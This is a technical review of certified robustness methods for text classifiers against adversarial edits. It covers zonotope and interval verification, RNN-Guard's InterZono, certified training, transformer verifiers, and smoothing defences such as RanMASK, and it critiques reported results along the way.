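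## Proving robustness when every token may change

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) let HotFlip change up to three characters in short film-review sentences, replacing each with one from a neighbouring key. A character-level classifier trained on HotFlip's attacks still labelled 74.9% of the sentences correctly. When they tested every permitted text instead, the classifier labelled all versions correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction into a positive one.

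Testing every permitted version was possible only because the sentences were short and the changes few, and even then one sentence had 1.4 million versions. Zhang and colleagues' threat model lets embeddings move continuously, so there are infinitely many inputs to test. Certification replaces the search with a calculation that covers all of them at once.

### Boxes and zonotopes

A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, first encloses all the permitted inputs in a shape that a few numbers can describe. It then works through the network layer by layer, each time computing a new shape that contains everything the layer could output. Finally, it finds the lowest margin that the final shape allows between the correct class and each wrong one. If every margin is positive, no permitted change can alter the label.

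The shapes are over-approximations, so they contain every possible output and usually some impossible ones. The impossible outputs can make a proof fail for a text on which the classifier is robust, but they can't produce a false proof. Certified robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of texts that are safe, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each number. Suppose a text has two tokens, each with a single number as its embedding, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. Let ε = 0.2. The correct class has the score $a = x_1 + x_2$ and the wrong class has the score $b = x_1 - x_2$, so the margin on the clean text is 0.6. When both tokens may move, $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1.3 and $b$ lies between −0.1 and 0.7. A verifier that uses boxes subtracts the highest $b$ from the lowest $a$, gets −0.2 and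 can't certify the text.

But those two extremes can't occur together, because the lowest $a$ requires $x_1 = 0.4$ and the highest $b$ requires $x_1 = 0.8$. A box doesn't capture the fact that both scores depend on the same token.

A zonotope does. It describes a list of numbers by a centre and a set of error terms:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i e_i, \qquad e_i \in [-1, 1]$$

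Each $\alpha_i$ is a vector that gives the effect of one source of uncertainty on every number in the list. The lowest and highest values are $\alpha_0 - \sum_i |\alpha_i|$ and $\alpha_0 + \sum_i |\alpha_i|$. In the example, $x_1 = 0.6 + 0.2e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.3 + 0.2e_2$, so

$$a = 0.9 + 0.2e_1 + 0.2e_2, \qquad b = 0.3 + 0.2e_1 - 0.2e_2, \qquad a - b = 0.6 + 0.4e_2$$

The shared term $e_1$ cancels, so the margin can't fall below 0.2 and the verifier certifies the text. The zonotope, plotted with $a$ and $b$ as the axes, is a diamond with half the area of the box around it.

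Arbitrary polyhedra can be even more precise, but they take much more computation. Du and colleagues chose zonotopes for Cert-RNN as a compromise between precision and computation, and Zhang and colleagues also used them for RNN-Guard.

### Why a larger input set loosens the bound

A zonotope passes through a linear layer exactly, as in the example. Tanh is a curve, so the verifier encloses it between two parallel lines over the range $[l, u]$ that its input can take. The method that Zhang and colleagues take from *Cert-RNN* gives both lines the slope of the straight line joining the curve's endpoints:

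$$k = \frac{\tanh(u) - \tanh(l)}{u - l}$$

If the upper line is $kx + c$ and the lower line is $kx + d$, the output becomes

$$kx + \frac{c + d}{2} + \frac{c - d}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}$$

The new error term covers the gap between the lines. This gap is small for a short piece of the curve, which is nearly straight. Doubling the input range from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 2 makes the gap about 3.5 times as wide, increasing it from about 0.08 to about 0.28.

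In a recurrent network, changing more tokens widens these ranges at every step. Take a network with a single hidden number, $h^{(t)} = \tanh(x^{(t)} + h^{(t-1)})$, and two tokens that both have the embedding 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the input to the second tanh has these ranges:

| Tokens that may move | Input to the second tanh | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.50 to 1.26 | 0.05 |
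| Second only | 0.46 to 1.46 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.00 to 1.76 | 0.24 |

The gap when both tokens change is larger than the other two gaps combined. In a longer text, this happens at each step, and every gap adds uncertainty to the next hidden state. When only one token changes, the verifier can calculate all the earlier hidden states exactly and only has to approximate from that token onwards.

Multi-frame certification is therefore harder because the attacker has more harmful inputs to choose from and because the verifier represents the permitted inputs less accurately. A low certified accuracy may result from either.

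### InterZono

The parallel lines can also allow outputs that tanh never produces. For inputs from 0 to 2, the upper line reaches 1.25 at 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. A plain box would give a tighter upper bound there, because tanh always increases and its output must lie between tanh(0) = 0 and tanh(2) = 0.96.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two shapes. An InterZono is the intersection of a main zonotope, which keeps track of how the numbers depend on each other, and a second zonotope that refines its bounds:

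$$\mathcal{D} = \mathcal{Z}_m \cap \mathcal{Z}_s$$

At a linear layer, the verifier transforms both shapes. Before a tanh, it computes the bounds of each and keeps the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds:

$$l = \max(l_m, l_s), \qquad u = \min(u_m, u_s)$$

It uses this narrower range to draw the parallel lines for the main zonotope and replaces the second shape with a box around the possible outputs. The narrower range leaves a smaller gap, which also benefits later steps.

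Zhang and colleagues prove that InterZono is at least as precise as an ordinary zonotope. The core of the proof is that the two shapes being intersected both contain every possible output, so their intersection does too, and it can't be larger than either one. They also prove that the time complexity is the same, so the extra work adds at most a constant factor.

The printed formula for the new box uses $l$ and $u$ where the argument requires tanh($l$) and tanh($u$). This is probably a misprint, because the corresponding formula for LSTMs applies the activation functions. The same error in code would be serious. For inputs between 1 and 2, tanh lies between 0.76 and 0.96, so a box from 1 to 2 would exclude every possible output.

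InterZono helped most with LSTMs. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, it raised certified robust accuracy from 6.80% to 14.81% on RT, a collection of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, and from 15.67% to 27.37% on Yelp reviews. The gains for GRUs were about one percentage point or less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of non-linear functions in an LSTM, which gives InterZono more places to tighten the bounds.

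The paper doesn't state the ε used for this comparison. The Yelp models' accuracies on unaltered texts match those of the models it trained with RNN-Guard, so the comparison probably used those models. If so, ε must have been above 0.03 for the film reviews, because at 0.03 the LSTM-32 trained with RNN-Guard reaches a much higher certified accuracy than in this comparison.

The reported timings only loosely support the claim that InterZono is as efficient as the ordinary zonotope. On Yelp, it took roughly 12% to 21% longer. On RT, the times look identical, but they are suspiciously close to the accuracies in the same rows (73.8 seconds and 73.78%, for example, or 74.5 seconds and 74.71%), so they may have been copied from the wrong column.

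### Training on the worst case

A verifier can't certify much about an ordinary classifier, because the bounds it computes grow too loose as they pass through the network. Certified training changes the classifier so that the bounds stay tight. For each training text, the program computes a shape that contains every output the allowed edits could produce, finds the point in that shape with the highest loss, and adjusts the network to lower that loss.

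With two classes, the worst-case loss depends only on the lowest possible margin $m_{\text{low}}$:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-m_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

In the two-token example, the clean margin of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.44. The worst-case loss is 0.60 when calculated with the zonotope and 0.80 with the box. Training lowers the worst-case loss partly by making the classifier more robust and partly by making the calculation less loose, so with a looser shape the network must meet a stricter condition than robustness requires.

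Most methods add the worst-case loss to the ordinary loss, because a classifier that gave every text the same scores would be completely stable but useless. Jia and colleagues also start with small boxes around the original words and expand them during training. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the certified accuracy of their convolutional network by five points.

### RNN-Guard's results

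Zhang and colleagues compared RNN-Guard with ordinary training, with training on FGSM and PGD attacks, and with the two methods that train against noise in one token, *Cert-RNN* and POPQORN+ (their adaptation of POPQORN). They measured every classifier against noise in all tokens. The results for LSTM-32 on RT at ε = 0.03 were:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Seconds per training epoch |
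|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.24% | 0.41% | 44.70% | 9 |
| On FGSM attacks | 75.89% | 1.00% | 62.23% | 23 |
| On PGD attacks | 75.95% | 0.65% | 62.14% | 153 |
| POPQORN+ | 74.77% | 0.97% | 38.91% | 461 |
| *Cert-RNN* | 74.61% | 0.69% | 36.19% | 14,393 |
| RNN-Guard | 73.94% | 65.29% | 67.61% | 3,487 |

RNN-Guard's lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are only 2.3 points apart, so taken at face value they give a close estimate of the true figure. For the classifier trained on PGD attacks, the certified lower bound is 0.65% and the upper bound is 62.14%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such defences lack robustness, but this doesn't follow from the certified figure alone, which may be low only because the verifier's bounds are loose for a network that wasn't trained to keep them tight.

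The comparison also doesn't show how much of the trained classifiers' improvement comes from InterZono. RNN-Guard uses a different shape from the *Cert-RNN* baseline and also lets every token change during training. Training with ordinary zonotopes or boxes around every token would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include it. Because one-token training does so badly here, most of the improvement could come from training against changes to every token.

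For this LSTM, RNN-Guard lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by only 1.3 points. The drop was 7.4 points for both a plain recurrent network with 32 hidden units (RNN-32) on RT and LSTM-32 on Yelp. Training time is a bigger obstacle. One epoch of RNN-Guard took 58 minutes on RT, about 370 times as long as ordinary training, and nearly 13 hours on Yelp. *Cert-RNN* took four hours per epoch on RT and failed to train several of the larger models because it ran out of time or memory.

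### Attacks that beat the certificate

Zhang and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with AdaptiveAutoAttack, a tool that searches for an effective combination of attack algorithm, settings and loss function. No attack within the permitted set can push accuracy below the certified figure. Yet this happened with all eight classifiers that they trained with RNN-Guard and tested this way:

| Data and model | Certified robust accuracy | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
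|---|---|---|
| RT, RNN-32 | 65.29% | 61.37% |
| RT, RNN-64 | 64.05% | 62.12% |
| RT, LSTM-32 | 65.29% | 56.80% |
| RT, LSTM-64 | 63.85% | 55.89% |
| RT, GRU-32 | 64.58% | 57.94% |
| RT, GRU-64 | 64.97% | 58.85% |
| Toxic comments, RNN-32 | 76.41% | 36.56% |
| Toxic comments, RNN-64 | 78.48% | 42.96% |

The adaptive attack on RNN-32 has a stated ε of 0.03, the same as the model's certificate. So either at least one of the two measurements is wrong, or they describe different models, texts or limits. Chance can't explain a gap of 40 points on the toxic comments. Zhang and colleagues say the adaptive results confirm that RNN-Guard is dependable and don't discuss the conflict.

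The problem also appears without RNN-Guard's own training. The RNN-32 trained on PGD attacks has a certified accuracy of 49.82% on RT, but its accuracy under the adaptive attack is 29.54%. This suggests that the verifier or the attack is the cause, since both are common to all the classifiers.

An attack that moved the embeddings further than ε would produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues adapted the tool to their input data and could easily have made a mistake in scaling or in enforcing the limit. A more serious possibility is that the verifier sometimes leaves out possible outputs. If the code used the misprinted tanh formula, it could issue false certificates for plain recurrent networks. But the conflict also affects LSTMs and GRUs, so that mistake alone probably wouldn't explain all of it.

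Anyone with the trained models could settle this by taking a text that the verifier certified and the attack broke, and checking whether each embedding stayed within ε. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the 65.29% as a reported result than as a proven guarantee. The answer doesn't affect the method itself, because the argument for combining a zonotope with a correct box is sound.

### Whether RNN-Guard was first

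Zhang and colleagues describe RNN-Guard as the first certified defence for recurrent networks against multi-frame attacks. They say the only two earlier certified defences for these networks, POPQORN and Cert-RNN, focus on one-frame attacks.

That description fits most of the earlier experiments but not the methods' capabilities. Ko and colleagues' formulas for POPQORN already allowed every frame to change. A year later, Ryou and colleagues certified LSTMs for speech while letting the attacker change every element of the recording, which is a multi-frame threat model, though for audio rather than text.

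*Cert-RNN* also handled the case where every frame may change. Du and colleagues call this a "more threatening scenario" in their slides on the method, and report that the certified limits then shrink "to some extent". They also state that POPQORN can't handle this scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Ko and colleagues' formulas, though they may have meant the available code. Tianyu Du and Shouling Ji worked on both *Cert-RNN* and the later RNN-Guard, so RNN-Guard's description of *Cert-RNN* is surprisingly narrow.

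Jia and colleagues had also certified classifiers, including an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, while allowing every word to change to any substitute on its list. They propagated boxes, which required new rules for the multiplications inside an LSTM. If one number lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and another between −0.5 and 1, the smallest and largest possible products are among the four products of the endpoints, so the product lies between −0.3 and 0.6.

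Their results on IMDB film reviews were:

| Training and network | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions, convolutional | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Worst-case, convolutional | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst-case, LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. An epoch of training took two to four times as long as usual, a much smaller slowdown than RNN-Guard's. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took more than three hours.

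The boxes worked well partly because Jia and colleagues passed each word's embedding through an extra trained layer before drawing the box. Training could then move the substitutes into positions that a box fits closely. Without this layer, they couldn't get the convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

They also considered the simpler solution of giving a word and its substitutes the same embedding. But substitutes have substitutes of their own, so this would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

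In their error analysis, the multi-frame genetic attack sometimes had to change many words to fool the ordinary convolutional network, 15 in one review. Against the network certified through worst-case training, it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed altogether. Training on random substitutions didn't have this effect, probably because a few random samples cover almost none of the possible combinations.

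Huang and colleagues worked at the same time on attackers who may change at most δ words or characters. A box around all the possible embeddings would be too large, because it would also contain texts in which every symbol has changed. They start instead from the texts with a single change, $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and stretch each change by a factor of δ away from the original text $x_0$. A text with δ changes is then an average of δ stretched points:

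$$x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\delta}(p_i - x_0) = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{\delta}\big[x_0 + \delta(p_i - x_0)\big]$$

The shape spanned by the stretched points and the original therefore contains every text with up to δ changes, and it has only $M + 1$ corners however large δ is. The verifier passes each corner through the first layer, draws a box around the results and propagates boxes through the remaining layers.

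They checked the trained classifiers by testing every permitted text, so these figures are exact:

| Data and permitted changes | Ordinary training | Training on HotFlip attacks | Worst-case training | Accuracy on unaltered texts, ordinary / worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 3 characters | 10.3% | 25.8% | 73.1% | 79.8% / 74.2% |
| Film-review sentences, 3 words | 69.8% | 74.6% | 76.5% | 84.8% / 81.7% |
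| AG's News, 2 characters | 65.1% | 81.6% | 87.1% | 89.5% / 87.6% |

Worst-case training helps most where the attacker has the most choices. With word substitutions, each sentence had at most 5,136 permitted versions, and training on attacks did nearly as well as worst-case training. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow convolutional networks and expected the bounds to loosen with more layers.

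ARC, a 2021 method, returns to LSTMs but certifies them against chosen combinations of text edits instead of noise in the embeddings. The earlier work rules out the broad form of Zhang and colleagues' claim. Their narrower contribution was to make noise in every embedding the main subject for recurrent text classifiers and to introduce a tighter shape for that noise.

### Transformers

Attention makes transformers harder to verify. The network multiplies vectors that all depend on the input and then applies softmax, so uncertain quantities multiply each other in every layer. Jia and colleagues derived a bound for softmax by giving one token its highest score $u_c$ and all the others their lowest scores $l_j$:

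$$\text{highest weight} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{l_j}}$$

This was enough for a small attention-based model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. With worst-case training, it reached 72.4% certified accuracy against substitutions in the second sentence. BERT's basic version is larger, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues call extending certified defences to such models extremely hard.

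DeepT, a verifier from 2021, adapts zonotopes to attention and can certify small transformers when every word may be replaced by any of its listed synonyms. Such a certificate holds against BERT-Attack only if the lists contain the replacements BERT generates. The certificate doesn't cover a DeepWordBug misspelling that splits into extra tokens.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, report much higher figures for BERT itself. They calculate how strongly each output of an attention layer can react to each input number, and add the total to the training loss as a penalty. They then derive a distance $R$ within which the prediction shouldn't change:

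$$R = \frac{m(X)}{\left\| \nabla h_c^{\top} A \right\|_q}$$

Here $m(X)$ is the margin, $A$ contains the limits on how the attention outputs react, and $\nabla h_c$ gives the effect of those outputs on the predicted class's score. The distance limits the total change to the text, not the change to each token.

They report 99.4% certified accuracy on IMDB for an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, but this is the share of predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. It can't be certified robust accuracy, which never exceeds ordinary accuracy, because their main results put the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews at only 91.9%. The 99.4% therefore isn't comparable with the other certified accuracies.

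The proof has a larger gap, because it limits only how far the predicted class's score can fall. Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 and the wrong class 1.0. If an attack lowers the correct class's score by 0.6, the drop is smaller than the 1.0 margin, so the prediction counts as safe under the formula. But if the same attack also raises the wrong class's score by 0.6, the wrong class wins by 1.6 to 1.4. A valid proof would limit the change in the difference between the scores. Bouri and colleagues also approximate the denominator in their experiments, whereas a certificate requires an upper bound on it.

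The training may still be a useful defence. Bouri and colleagues report that accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 5.8% to 72.9% on IMDB, and from 3.5% to 43.4% on QNLI, a set of question-and-sentence pairs. These results cover one attack and don't guarantee robustness against others.

### Guarantees from voting

In randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common label. If the vote is decisive enough, a small change to the text can't overturn it. The proof concerns the random copies and doesn't trace possible values through the layers, so the method works with a network of any size. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the classifier on its own, and it holds only with high probability because the defender estimates the vote from a sample.

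Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, a different group from RNN-Guard's, add normally distributed noise to the embeddings. Let $p_A$ be the share of votes for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. If the attacker replaces one word, the label is safe as long as the word's embedding moves by less than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

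where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For $d$ replaced words, each moving by up to $D$, the noise must satisfy

$$\sigma \ge \frac{2\sqrt{d}\, D}{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}$$

With a vote of 90% to 10%, proving robustness to one changed word requires a noise level σ of at least 0.78$D$. For nine changed words, about as many as BERT-Attack changed in an average IMDB review, σ must be at least 2.3$D$. A 40% limit allows 86 changed words in such a review, which requires σ to be more than 7$D$. That much noise would probably make it hard for the classifier to keep a 90% majority.

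The theorem also assumes the same noise for the original and the altered text. But the method sets the noise for each word by how far away its synonyms are, so replacing a word can change the noise. In their main tests, Zhang, Yao and colleagues report accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. Under BERT-Attack, their defended BERT classified 38.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 10.5% for BERT without a defence.

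Masking gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on distances or synonym lists. RanMASK hides most of the words at random in each copy, so many copies of an altered text contain none of the attacker's changes. For a text of $T$ words with $d$ replacements, if each copy shows $s$ words, the probability that it shows none of the replacements is

$$q = \binom{T-d}{s} \bigg/ \binom{T}{s}$$

Such a copy looks the same whether it comes from the original or the altered text. At worst, every other copy changes its vote from the correct label to a wrong one, so the correct label keeps at least $p_A - (1 - q)$ of the votes. The correct label is certain to win if this share is more than half.

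Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy shows ten of them. Even if every copy of the original gets the right label, this argument covers at most six replaced words. To cover 29 replaced words, each copy can show at most two words, and to cover the 30 that DeepWordBug can misspell, each copy can show only one.

One-word copies would also cover the 40 replacements that BERT-Attack's 40% limit permits in such a text, but only if the correct label won more than 90% of the votes. A classifier that sees one word at a time is unlikely to reach that share, so the guarantee is more realistic for a typical successful attack, which changes far fewer words. RanMASK's protection was modest in practice: BERT with RanMASK was 35.2% accurate on IMDB under BERT-Attack in tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues. Bouri and colleagues list a similar figure, 36.9%.

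Text-CRS, another smoothing method, extends the guarantees to inserted, deleted and reordered words, using a different kind of noise for each operation. Bouri and colleagues list its accuracy on IMDB as 84.4% under TextFooler, but give no result for BERT-Attack. They object that smoothing methods often assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. The objection applies to guarantees based on synonym lists, but not to RanMASK's, which is based on the number of changed words.

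*CERT-ED* deletes words instead of masking them, which lets it cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. If it deletes each word with probability $p$, a copy loses all traces of $r$ word edits with probability $p^r$. The same argument as for masking then requires

$$p_A - (1 - p^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

BERT-Attack changed about seven words in an average AG's News article. To certify an article against seven such edits, *CERT-ED* would have to delete at least 90.6% of its words, leaving about four of 43, and the classifier would still have to label every shortened copy correctly. To certify against DeepWordBug's full budget of 30 misspelled words, it would have to delete 97.7%, leaving one word per article on average.
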